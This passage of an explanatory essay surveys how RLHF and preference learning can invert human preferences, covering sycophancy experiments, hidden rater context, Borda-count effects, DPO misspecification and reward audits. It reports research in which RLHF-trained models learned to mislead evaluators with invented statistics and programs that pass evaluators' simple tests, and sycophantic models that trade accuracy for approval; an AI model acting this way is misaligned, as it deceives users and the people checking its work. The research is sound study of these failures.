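The human evidence is weaker than the simulation. The immediate ratings differed by only 0.05 points, which could easily be chance, so people failed to notice that one chatbot was worse but didn't clearly prefer it. Among those who used the worse chatbot, immediate ratings also had no significant correlation with true scores. A reward model trained on these ratings would learn almost nothing about which chatbot to prefer, which is an extreme case of blurring.

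Showing raters a simulated outcome helps because the outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed. A prediction that the television will disappoint may be inaccurate, but the chatbot can't make it more favorable by exaggerating.

### Wrong answers that persuade

Raters also make mistakes when they have all the evidence but little time to check it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. The answers and programs came from small language models before and after RLHF. In two versions of the passage task, the reward came from models of human judgment. For programs, the language model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests in a larger set, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their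 own.

| | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The proportion of correct answers barely changed. On the passages, the trained models became better at defending wrong answers, for example with invented statistics. Their programs were harder to read and more often passed the evaluators' tests despite being wrong. Training models on actual correctness instead improved the answers, which misled people far less often.

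These figures show that approval became weaker evidence of correctness, but they don't establish a reversal, which would require people to approve a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. In the first row's setup, people's overall error rate rose to 58.5%, but an error rate above 50% can occur without a reversal when wrong answers outnumber right ones. For example, if 70% of answers are wrong, and people approve 65% of the wrong answers and 75% of the right ones, they make mistakes 53% of the time but still approve right answers at a higher rate.

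In individual cases, human raters can prefer the worse answer. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58%. Both programs were wrong, but the worse one passed every test the evaluators wrote, while programs like the better one often failed the first test.

### Answers that agree with the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Sharma and colleagues drew attention to its connection with RLHF in 2023. They found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia report in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma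 and colleagues also found that training models to satisfy such preferences sometimes sacrificed truthfulness.

Raters who like answers that agree with the user will prefer a false answer that agrees over a true correction only if they value agreement more than truth. Suppose they give 2 points for truth and 1 point for agreement. The correction still wins, but by 1 point instead of the 2 it would win by if they gave no points for agreement.

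Shapira and colleagues worked out when this happens on average. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and compare answers that endorse it with answers that correct it. For each such pair, P is the probability that raters prefer the endorsement. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, the learned reward favors endorsement on average exactly when

$$\text{average of } \ln\frac{P}{1 - P} > 0$$

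Counting how often endorsement wins can therefore mislead. If raters prefer an endorsement to each of nine corrections 55% of the time, but to a tenth, excellent correction only 5% of the time, the learned reward favors correction on average, even though endorsement wins nine of the ten comparisons.

To see how common the problem is, researchers took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and generated 64 answers endorsing the belief and 64 correcting it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers increased, the one they kept became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favored endorsement and less sycophantic on the others.

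This is a true reversal on about a third of the prompts, but the reward still favored the better answer on most prompts. Because the test scored answers with reward models, it can't show whether the raters' judgments or the training caused the reversals. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that rater is likely to hold the misconception in the prompt.

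Experiments on advice provide more direct evidence. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 804 people a description of a conflict and an AI's answer that either took the user's side or didn't. Another 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with one of two chatbots.

| Effect of the sycophantic AI | Described conflict | Own conflict |
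|---|---|---|
| Rating of the answers' quality | +9% | +9% |
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

The conflicts described to participants came from an online forum whose users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. By that standard the sycophantic answers were worse, but participants rated them higher, so the average preference was reversed. The second group's result is less certain because no outsider judged their conflicts, and some people in that group may have been right not to apologize. Treating less willingness to make amends as a harm is also a value judgment, though a reasonable one for most quarrels with friends and family.

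Some people may want sycophancy for its own sake. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Their choice may correctly show that they wanted to feel understood. A learner would be wrong only if it treated the choice as a judgment of the advice.

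Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told one to put accuracy ahead of agreement and two to be sycophantic to different degrees, and gave the fourth, the baseline, no special instructions. On neutral questions, all four were about equally accurate. They then measured how often each version gave the right answer after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong one. Separately, 200 people each discussed topics such as a four-day workweek with one of the versions and rated it on five-point scales.

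| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Respect, compared with the objective version | Satisfaction, compared with the objective version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The most accurate version got the lowest ratings, although the researchers had told it to be respectful. But people rated it in discussions that had no right answer, so the experiment can't show that they would prefer a false answer to a true one. They may have disliked its manner. The other three versions' ratings didn't differ significantly even though accuracy fell from 59.6% to 8.7%, so those ratings were uninformative about accuracy rather than reversed.

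The experiment also found no significant difference between versions in how often people changed their opinion ratings, which they did in about 37% of discussions. In a separate test, 198 people used the same four versions for feedback on emails they had written. The final emails were about equally good in every group, so the objective version, though less popular, didn't give better help in that task.

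### Judging decisions by adding up rewards

Raters can also judge correctly while the learner misunderstands what they are judging. When developers train robots, they often show people two short clips of behavior and ask which is better. The standard human model assumes that people add up the rewards within each clip and prefer the higher total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how good the decisions were. They measure this by *regret*, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best that was possible from its starting point:

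$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \big(\text{rewards in the clip} + V(\text{end})\big)$$

V is the highest total reward available from a given position onwards. This version of the formula applies when each action has only one possible result. The chance that a rater prefers clip A to clip B is a logistic function of B's regret minus A's.

In one example, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall it hasn't yet hit, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The standard model predicts that people will prefer the first clip because only the second contains a penalty, but most people would probably prefer the second.

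The difference is easy to calculate for a delivery robot that loses 1 point for each step on ordinary road, loses 2 for each step on bricks, and gains 50 for reaching its destination. The shortest route crosses two brick squares and then two ordinary ones, so V is 50 − 6 = 44 at the start. One clip shows the robot crossing the bricks, and the other shows it taking two steps along ordinary road, away from the destination.

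| Clip | Rewards in the clip | V at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards over the bricks | −4 | 48 | 0 |
| Backwards on ordinary road | −2 | 42 | 4 |

Someone who adds up rewards picks the backwards clip 88% of the time, while someone who judges by regret picks the forwards clip 98% of the time. If people judge by regret but the learner assumes that they add up rewards, it will infer that the forwards clip earned 4 points more than the backwards one. Even though the raters made no mistake, a learner that considers only the road surface will reverse the weight on bricks, concluding that each step on them is 2 points better than a step on ordinary road when it is really 1 point worse.

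A learner that can reward each move separately may do less harm. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when a learner treats the quality of a decision as its reward. In the delivery example, the best moves would get 0 points and all others would get negative points, so the robot would still find the best route on this map. If the map changed so that the bricks led away from the destination, the robot could go the wrong way with the same rewards.

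The standard model can reverse a whole task even when raters do add up rewards. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 points to every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so people's comparisons don't change. But the robot now gains 1 point per step and does best by never reaching the goal. The comparisons fit both reward functions equally well, so they can't show which one is right. Under the regret model, the two reward functions would produce different comparisons, because the added points change which decisions are best.

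Knox and colleagues collected comparisons from people who watched clips of a delivery task like the one above. Regret predicted their choices better than total reward did, and learning with the regret model tended to produce policies that served people's interests better. In tasks that end when the robot reaches its goal, the standard model failed catastrophically unless the researchers added a fix for the constant. This is good evidence that using the wrong human model does damage, although we can't tell from a better average fit how many individual preferences the standard model reversed.

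The two models agree when both clips start from the same position and run to the end of the task, provided each action has only one possible result. Comparing two complete answers to one prompt is much like this. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the main method of fine-tuning language models with RLHF can be derived from either model. The difference between the models matters more when raters compare unfinished work, such as the first hour of an agent's attempt at a long programming task. An agent that spends that hour writing tests may have less to show than one that has rushed out half the program, but a rater may rightly prefer the first agent's work because its finished program is likely to be better.

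## How can training reverse a preference that raters expressed correctly?

In the delivery example, the raters judged correctly, but the learner misinterpreted what they were judging. Training can also reverse a preference when the learner interprets every comparison correctly, because it may combine answers from people who want different things or fit a model too simple to represent what they want.

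### One reward for people who disagree

*Hidden context* is anything that affects a person's judgment but that the reward model doesn't receive. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a company whose chatbot helps American high school students apply to college. The company asks users which answers they find more helpful. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students, but most users come from richer families and prefer answers that leave it out. The reward model doesn't receive users' family incomes, so it learns to give higher scores to answers that leave out the grant.

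Suppose that mentioning the grant costs 80% of users 1 point, because it wastes their time, and gains the other 20% 10 points, because it helps them afford college. The average effect is positive:

$$0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 10 = +1.2$$

If all users pick the answer they prefer, the answer that mentions the grant wins 20% of comparisons. A Bradley–Terry learner gives it a reward of ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 relative to the other answer. This figure would be the same even if the grant were worth 1,000 points to the poorer students, because a comparison records which answer a person prefers but not how strongly. If poorer students each gain 10 points and other users each lose 1, the learned preference has the wrong sign whenever poorer students make up between 9% and 50% of users.

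Users' random mistakes give a little information about how strong their preferences are. If every user is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, richer users choose the answer with the grant 27% of the time, and poorer users choose it almost every time. That answer then wins 42% of comparisons, so the preference is still reversed, but less strongly.

This is a reversal only if the average is the right standard. Most users did want the shorter answer, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous to let the people with the most extreme preferences decide. The company needn't choose between the two groups here, because a chatbot could ask about each student's finances and mention the grant only to those who need it.

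### Ranking options by how often they win

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when raters compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley–Terry learner ranks options by their *Borda count*, which is the share of raters who prefer an option to another, averaged over all the other options. This equals the option's average percentile in the raters' own rankings. If a rater's favorite option becomes ten times as valuable to her, its percentile stays the same, and so does its Borda count.

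An option can therefore lose even if it has the highest average value and a majority prefers it to every alternative. The paper gives this example, in which everyone who values A at 10 also values B at 3:

| Option | Value to raters | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 to 60% of them, 0 to the rest | 6 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 to 90% of them, 1 to the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 to everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

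Raters prefer A to both B and C by 60 to 40, but they prefer B to C by 90 to 10, so the learned reward ranks B first. If the raters had never seen C, A would have come first. Raters who understand this have a reason to lie, because someone who likes A best and B second can help A by claiming to prefer C to B.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a more favorable result by Xiao and colleagues (2025), who showed that RLHF follows majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. But following the majority wouldn't help the students who need the grant.

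Collecting more comparisons won't reveal the average preference. Suppose half of a population gains 3 points from an option and the other half loses 1, for an average of +1. In a second population, half gains 1 point and half loses 3, for an average of −1. If people always pick what they prefer, both populations split evenly, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them. A learner that could observe how much each person valued each option would recover the average by ordinary least-squares regression, although real people asked to rate the options may use the scale differently.

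Hidden context doesn't always cause a reversal. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned ranking normally matches the ranking by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to each option independently. Raters' passing moods might work this way, but income doesn't, because it affects how people value one particular kind of answer.

### Two instructions, one reward model

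Merging judgments made under different instructions can have the same effect as merging judgments from different people. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which raters had picked the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. Because it was possible to tell from the prompts which instruction applied, they had a language model relabel half of the data under the opposite instruction. They then tested reward models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

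| Training data | Harmful answer scored above the safe one | Accuracy at picking the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, scored cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

A rater can correctly judge a harmful answer to be more helpful than a harmless one. In one example, the prompt asks for an encyclopedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign, and the article is more helpful than a refusal. The reward model trained on judgments of both helpfulness and harmlessness scored the article higher.

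The last row shows the researchers' remedy, *distributional preference learning*. It estimates a range of rewards for each answer, and the cautious version scores the answer by the bottom of that range. Answers that are helpful but harmful tend to have a wide range, so their scores fall. The remedy halved the rate of harmful choices, but a second version reduced it only to 20.3%. The amount of variation a model leaves unexplained can also serve as a warning sign.

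### A reward that contradicts every rater

Borda count can't reverse a unanimous preference. If everyone prefers X to Y, then anyone who prefers Y to some third option also prefers X to it, so X wins more comparisons than Y. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern et al., 2024) shows that this guarantee no longer holds when the reward has to be a weighted sum of features.

The paper's construction uses six options with two features. In this example, the options are answers and the features are detail and courtesy, both measured relative to answer C. Two of the three raters give detail a weight of 1 and courtesy a weight of 4. The third gives detail a weight of −1 and courtesy a weight of 0. The last column shows the Bradley–Terry fit when all three raters compare every pair.

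| Answer | Detail | Courtesy | Value to two raters | Value to the third | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 6 | −2 | 0.93 |
| A′ | 1.9 | 1 | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.51 |
| B′ | 0.9 | 1 | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.04 |

All three raters prefer C′ to C. Two like the extra courtesy more than they mind the lost detail, and the third prefers less detail. But the learned weights are about 0.42 for detail and 0.09 for courtesy, which put C′ below C.

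The weight on courtesy is low because of the comparisons among A, B and C. Two-thirds of the raters prefer A to B, and the same two-thirds prefer B to C, so the fit makes the two gaps similar. A has one more unit of detail than B, and B has one more unit of both detail and courtesy than C. If the gaps are similar, the extra unit of courtesy can't be worth much. Two raters care four times as much about courtesy as about detail, but their rankings of A, B and C don't show it. Their choice of C′ over C does, but C′ and C are so alike that this comparison has little influence on the weights.

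A weighted sum with positive weights would have respected the unanimous preference if it had weighted courtesy more than twice as much as detail. The Bradley–Terry fit does not produce such weights because they predict the other comparisons less well. Ge and colleagues prove that the same failure can occur with a broad family of other fitting methods.

### Why a small agreement loses to a large disagreement

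*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares the problem to a limited budget. When raters disagree, large weights increase the loss because they produce confident predictions that are wrong about some of the raters, so disagreement limits how large the weights can be. Within that limit, comparisons that are common or involve very different answers have the most influence. The fit may then get a small difference wrong even though every rater agrees on it.

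Hollender and Kraiczy also proved that unanimous preferences can still reverse with a richer reward model, whether it is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitable limits on its parameters. The examples need more options as the model becomes more flexible, because a flexible enough model can fit any particular set of options without reversing a unanimous preference. Their example for a polynomial of degree d has d(d + 1) + 2 options, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10.

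Balanced data can also help. Each comparison has a direction (the mix of features that separates the two answers) and a length (how far apart the answers are). Hollender and Kraiczy proved that a weighted sum respects unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, provided at least two raters differ. Even coverage without equal lengths isn't enough. Developers can equalize the lengths by rescaling, but they may need to reweight the data or collect more to even out the directions. The theorem assumes perfectly even coverage, and the researchers leave open how many real comparisons would come close enough.

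They think the problem matters most when developers judge answers against a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. One answer will often be better by all three principles, whereas a large group of raters will seldom all prefer the same answer. In such a case, a reversal would mean that the reward model gives a higher score to the answer that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful.

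### What it costs to respect unanimity

Ge and colleagues propose choosing the weights differently. They consider only rankings that a weighted sum can produce and that respect every unanimous preference, and among these they favor options that beat many others by majority vote. They assume that a weighted sum also describes each rater's own ranking, which guarantees that at least one such ranking exists.

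In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) drop that assumption by letting each option's reward depart from the weighted sum by its own correction. They find the smallest total correction that satisfies all unanimous preferences and as many majority preferences as their method can keep. Satisfying every majority preference may be impossible, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. They also note a mistaken value in Ge and colleagues' proof. It is easy to correct, and the raters' weights in the example above avoid it.

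In the worst case, the total correction grows with the square of the number of options. It was far smaller on real data, where five people had ranked four AI-written statements on each of many topics. For 2,000 statements, the total was about 0.002, compared with a worst case of 10. But developers can't use the corrections to score new answers, because each one belongs to an answer already in the data. The researchers therefore developed a second method that also penalizes mistakes by the weighted sum itself, and compared it with Bradley–Terry:

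| Preferences reversed by the weighted sum | Bradley–Terry | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| Majority but not unanimous | 22.71% | 1.72% |

Bradley–Terry reversed about one unanimous preference in 45. It reversed majority preferences ten times as often, although some of those reversals may be reasonable if the majority was narrow. These figures come from the comparisons used for fitting, so they don't show which method would do better on new statements. Both methods used fixed features from an existing language model. Developers usually train the whole network, which gives the reward model more freedom to fit what raters want.

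### When the language model serves as its own reward model

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) is a popular alternative to RLHF because it doesn't need a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the best policy given earlier, in which the probability of a text y is proportional to ρ(y)e^{r(y)/λ}. Solving this formula for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \lambda \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)} + \text{constant}$$

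where π is the trained model's probability, ρ is the original model's and λ is the weight of the KL penalty. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry model and adjusts the language model until it predicts the raters' choices. An answer's reward is then a measure of how much more likely training has made it.

DPO gives the same result as RLHF if the language model can represent any set of probabilities, but a real model has too few parameters to do that. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO chooses, from the reward functions the model can express, the one closest to the raters' own. Each pair of answers counts towards closeness in proportion to how often raters compared it.

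In their example, three answers have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and each starts with a probability of one third. The language model has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to

$$e^{\theta}, \quad e^{-\theta}, \quad 1$$

Making the first answer more likely makes the second less likely. DPO can learn only rewards of the form (a, −a, 0).

Suppose nearly all of the comparisons are between the first answer and the third. Raters choose the first 73% of the time, as Bradley–Terry predicts for a gap of 1 point, so DPO sets a to about 1. The second answer, which is the best, gets a reward of −1 and ends up last. With λ = 1, the results are as follows:

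| Training | Learned rewards | Probability of the best answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between answers 1 and 3 | (1, −1, 0) | 9% | 0.85 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each comparison | (−0.43, 0.43, 0) | 48% | 1.17 |
| RLHF with an accurate reward model | (1, 2, 0) | 66% | 1.42 |

The model of human behavior is correct in this example, because the raters follow Bradley–Terry exactly. The error comes from the *policy class*, the set of policies the language model can represent. Even unlimited data wouldn't help if the mix of comparisons stayed the same. RLHF trains the same one-parameter language model, but it learns the rewards correctly because it learns them separately.

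Comparing answers 1 and 3 about 3.6 times as often as each of the other two pairs is enough to make DPO favor the wrong answer. With balanced comparisons, DPO ranks the best answer first but still reverses one pair. Answer 3 always ranks between the other two, so answer 1 comes last when answer 2 comes first.

### A repair for DPO

Gopalan and colleagues' repair, *AuxDPO*, gives each answer in the training data an extra adjustable number. These numbers absorb the part of the true reward that the language model can't express. In the example, the true rewards split into two parts:

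$$(1, 2, 0) = (-0.5,\, 0.5,\, 0) + (1.5,\, 1.5,\, 0)$$

The language model can express the first part, which points in the right direction. The second part adds the same amount to answers 1 and 2. A small change in θ raises the probability of one by as much as it lowers that of the other, so the second part has almost no effect on which policy is best. A penalty during training restricts the extra numbers to parts like the second. AuxDPO then comes close to the result of RLHF, provided λ is large enough to keep the language model near its starting point.

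The researchers tested AuxDPO on three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and it beat DPO in all 12 main comparisons. In a separate test, they trained the largest model on general preference data and gave it exam questions from many subjects. Its accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. This is good evidence that the extra numbers help, but not that they help by preventing reversals, because the tests didn't measure how often DPO reversed a preference.

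DPO can also leave a worse answer more likely than a better one without learning the wrong reward. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, examine cases where the original model strongly favors an answer that people like less. Suppose it makes the worse answer 20 times as likely as the better one, and the true gap in reward is 1 point. With λ = 1, the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the better answer's odds by 2.7, so the worse answer is still about 7 times as likely. Yang and colleagues propose adding a constraint that pushes the better answer's probability above the worse one's. They acknowledge that RLHF would also leave the worse answer more likely here, because it keeps the policy close to the original model.

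### Which of these reversals can developers remove?

More comparisons of the same kind don't remove any of these reversals, but the other remedies depend on the cause:

| Cause | Richer model | Balanced sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Raters differ in ways the reward model doesn't know about | Helps only if it also receives the missing context | Can change the ranking, but doesn't recover the average |
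| The reward has to be a weighted sum | Works for a given dataset if the model is flexible enough | Prevents unanimous reversals under ideal conditions |
| The language model can't express the true reward (DPO) | Works if the model can express it | Can put the best answer first, without a guarantee |

Hidden context is the hardest of these to deal with, because the comparisons don't contain the information the learner needs. A company that doesn't know its users' incomes could fit their choices about the grant perfectly and see nothing wrong. To find the error, it would have to ask users about their circumstances, or about how much information on the grant matters to them.

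In the other two cases, the raters' own choices contradict the learned reward. All three raters chose C′ over C, and people would usually choose the best of the three answers over either of the others. A developer could find the error by comparing the learned reward with those choices, but in the DPO example there may be very few of them, because the reversal happens when raters seldom compare the best answer with the others.

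## Which reversals show up in data already collected?

A developer can easily compare a learned reward with the choices it was inferred from, and several other checks also work on existing data. But checks that test only whether choices are consistent cannot detect a person who always chooses what she wants least.

Economists' standard consistency test is the *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP). If a person chooses x when y is available, she reveals that x is at least as good for her as y, and a chain of such choices can link options that were never offered together. Her choices fail the test if a chain implies that x is at least as good as y while another choice reveals that y is strictly better. Suppose two women like curry best, then pasta, then salad. One chooses her favorite dish from every menu and the other chooses her least favorite.

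| On offer | Takes her favorite | Takes her least favorite |
|---|---|---|
| Curry, pasta, salad | Curry | Salad |
| Curry, pasta | Curry | Pasta |
| Pasta, salad | Pasta | Salad |
| Curry, salad | Curry | Salad |

Even if we count every choice as a strict preference, the choices in each column are consistent. The second woman minimizes u, which is the same as maximizing −u, so her choices consistently rank salad above pasta and pasta above curry. She is Armstrong and Mindermann's opposite planner, and she passes any test that checks only whether some ranking explains her choices.

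Economists usually apply GARP to purchases at different prices, where it also assumes that more is better. Some people who choose badly then fail the test. Suppose a woman has to spend exactly €6, gets 3 points from each curry and 1 from each salad, and always buys the worst basket. When both dishes cost €1, she buys six salads. When curry costs €6 and salad €1, she buys one curry. Her first purchase implies, under GARP, that she strictly prefers six salads to one curry, because she could have bought one curry and had €5 left. Her second implies that she likes one curry at least as much as six salads, because she could have bought either for €6. These preferences contradict each other, so she fails. But if curry always costs less than three times as much as salad, she buys only salad and passes.

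Consistency tests are better at catching reversals that occur only some of the time. If someone takes curry over salad at lunch and salad over curry late at night, the two choices contradict each other. The cereal customer also fails the test, because she takes oats while muesli is in stock, then takes muesli while oats are still there. The test doesn't show which choice is the mistake in either case. Careless people also fail, even though a Boltzmann-rational learner could infer their preferences correctly, while the peanut shopper, whose choices are consistent, passes.

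### When no reward explains the behavior

A learner can also check whether its human model fits by looking for choices that the model explains poorly, even if none are impossible under it. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) built a robot that does this by inferring the rationality parameter β along with the reward weights, instead of fixing β in advance. If the person's behavior looks almost random under every reward function the robot can represent, the robot infers a low β for all of them.

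In one example, a robot arm learned how to move a cup from a shelf to a table. It could represent three concerns: moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table, and keeping it away from a laptop. A person's slightly clumsy demonstration of keeping the cup low gave a moderately high β and the right weights on these concerns. The robot couldn't represent keeping the cup away from the person's body, and a perfect simulated demonstration of this gave the lowest values of β and left the robot unsure about every weight. In that case, a robot can stop and ask what the person meant, or ignore the correction.

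Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may still explain an input fairly well when the person wants something the robot can't represent. Suppose she wants the cup farther from herself, and the laptop is on the far side of the table, so that moving the cup away from herself also moves it towards the laptop. A robot that can give the laptop either a positive or a negative weight may conclude with high confidence that she wants the cup over the laptop. More varied demonstrations, including some with the laptop elsewhere, would help. A robot that can represent more concerns needs more of these demonstrations, because it can explain more inputs in the wrong way.

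A model may fit perfectly only because the data provide no way to test it. The canteen survey that ranked pasta above curry had three comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry learner matched all three exactly by adjusting three gaps. If the survey had also compared pasta with salad, the learner would have predicted that the respondent picks pasta 94% of the time, but with her 10% error rate she would have picked it only 89% of the time. That mismatch would have revealed the wrong link function. It would not have revealed a reversal of all her answers, because every gap would have changed sign and the fit would have been the same.

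### Variation that the reward leaves unexplained

The ranges of reward that distributional preference learning estimates also give a measure of how much hidden context matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues define it as

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the average reward across answers}}{\text{that variance} + \text{average variance within each answer}}$$

A value of 1 means the answers account for all the variation in reward. The researchers fitted two versions of the method to raters' judgments of helpfulness, harmlessness, and both together.

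| Training data | r², first version | r², second version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected that the merged data contained something the model didn't account for. But no threshold is universal, because a value of 0.53 indicated mixed instructions in one version and a single instruction in the other.

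A developer can also use the variance within each answer to find which answers the raters disagree about. In the earlier example, where option A lost to option B despite having the highest average value, r² would be only 0.27 if the method recovered the raters' values exactly, and almost all of the unexplained variance would belong to A. The developer would still have to find out what divided the raters. But if all the raters make the same mistake, such as preferring a log that hides its errors, there would be no disagreement to detect and r² would be high.

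### Auditing a fitted reward

If several raters have judged each pair of answers, a developer can, as Nasipuri and colleagues did, list the pairs on which all the raters agreed and count how many the reward model ranks the other way. This audit catches errors caused by a model too simple to represent what raters want. It can't catch errors in the raters' own judgments, so a reward model that reproduces their shared mistakes gets a perfect score.

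Small groups also agree by chance. Five people who pick at random will be unanimous on one pair in 16, and even a good reward model would contradict about half of those unanimous choices. Ten people who pick at random will be unanimous on only about one pair in 500.

Another audit is to fit the reward separately to different groups of raters. If the college-advice company had recorded its users' schools, it might have found that answers about the Pell Grant had a positive reward at poorer schools and a negative one at richer ones. The company would then have to decide how to handle a disagreement that the average had hidden. Raters can also be grouped by the instructions they were given, for example to judge helpfulness or harmlessness. This audit needs a record of what divides the raters, or at least of something related to it.

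Developers can also refit the reward after changing how much each comparison counts. Equal weights would put the right answer first in the DPO example, and enough extra weight on the comparison between C and C′ would correct the result in Ge and colleagues' example. A preference that changes direction when the weights change depends on which comparisons the developer happened to collect. But if raters rarely compared two answers, the reweighted result depends on very few judgments, and if they never did, the data contain no direct comparison of those answers to reweight.

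### How wrong would an assumption have to be?

When the records omit something important, a *sensitivity analysis* can calculate how strong its influence would have to be to change the sign of an estimate. The canteen economist estimated a price weight of +0.5. By the formula for omitted-variable bias, the customer's true weight is negative only if unrecorded features add more than 0.5 points for each extra euro of price. If each unit of quality is worth 3 points, quality would have to rise by more than a sixth of a unit per euro, and someone who has eaten there could judge whether that is likely.

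Economists often have no such knowledge, so they judge the missing features by comparison with the recorded ones. In a widely used method that Emily Oster published in 2019, δ measures how strongly the missing features are related to the feature of interest, relative to the recorded ones. Researchers typically report the δ at which the true effect would be zero and treat a result as robust if that δ is above 1.

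Masten and Poirier (2022), in *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients*, show that the true effect can have the opposite sign at a much smaller δ. They prove that the threshold for a change of sign is at most 1 unless the researcher limits the size of the bias.

An effect can become negative at a smaller δ than it needs to become zero, because a single value of δ can be compatible with up to three different effects, some of them enormous when δ is near 1. Suppose unrecorded quality rose almost exactly in step with price. A huge dislike of high prices, offset by a huge liking for quality, would then produce nearly the same ratings as a mild liking for high prices. As δ increases, the set of possible effects can therefore suddenly include large negative numbers without ever having included zero.

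Their main example is a study of 229 German towns and cities, which found that more people joined the Nazi Party where there were more clubs and associations. The table shows how large δ must be to overturn that result. Each column is for a different assumption about how much of the variation in party membership the missing features could explain.

| What δ would have to produce | They explain all the remaining variation | They raise the explained share by 30% |
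|---|---|---|
| An effect of exactly zero | 32.0 | 331.5 |
| The opposite sign | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| The opposite sign, with a bias of at most 3 times the estimate | 0.59 | 1.48 |
| The opposite sign, with a bias of at most twice the estimate | 0.68 | 2.83 |

The two figures in the first row are absolute values, since δ is negative there. Reporting 32 would be very misleading about how secure the sign is. The finding looks reasonably robust only if the missing features explain little and the bias is moderate.

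Masten and Poirier found the same pattern when they reanalyzed 111 published estimates that counted as robust by the usual standard. The median δ needed to reduce the effect to zero was 9.0, but the median needed to change its sign was only 2.2, even when they limited the bias to ten times the estimate.

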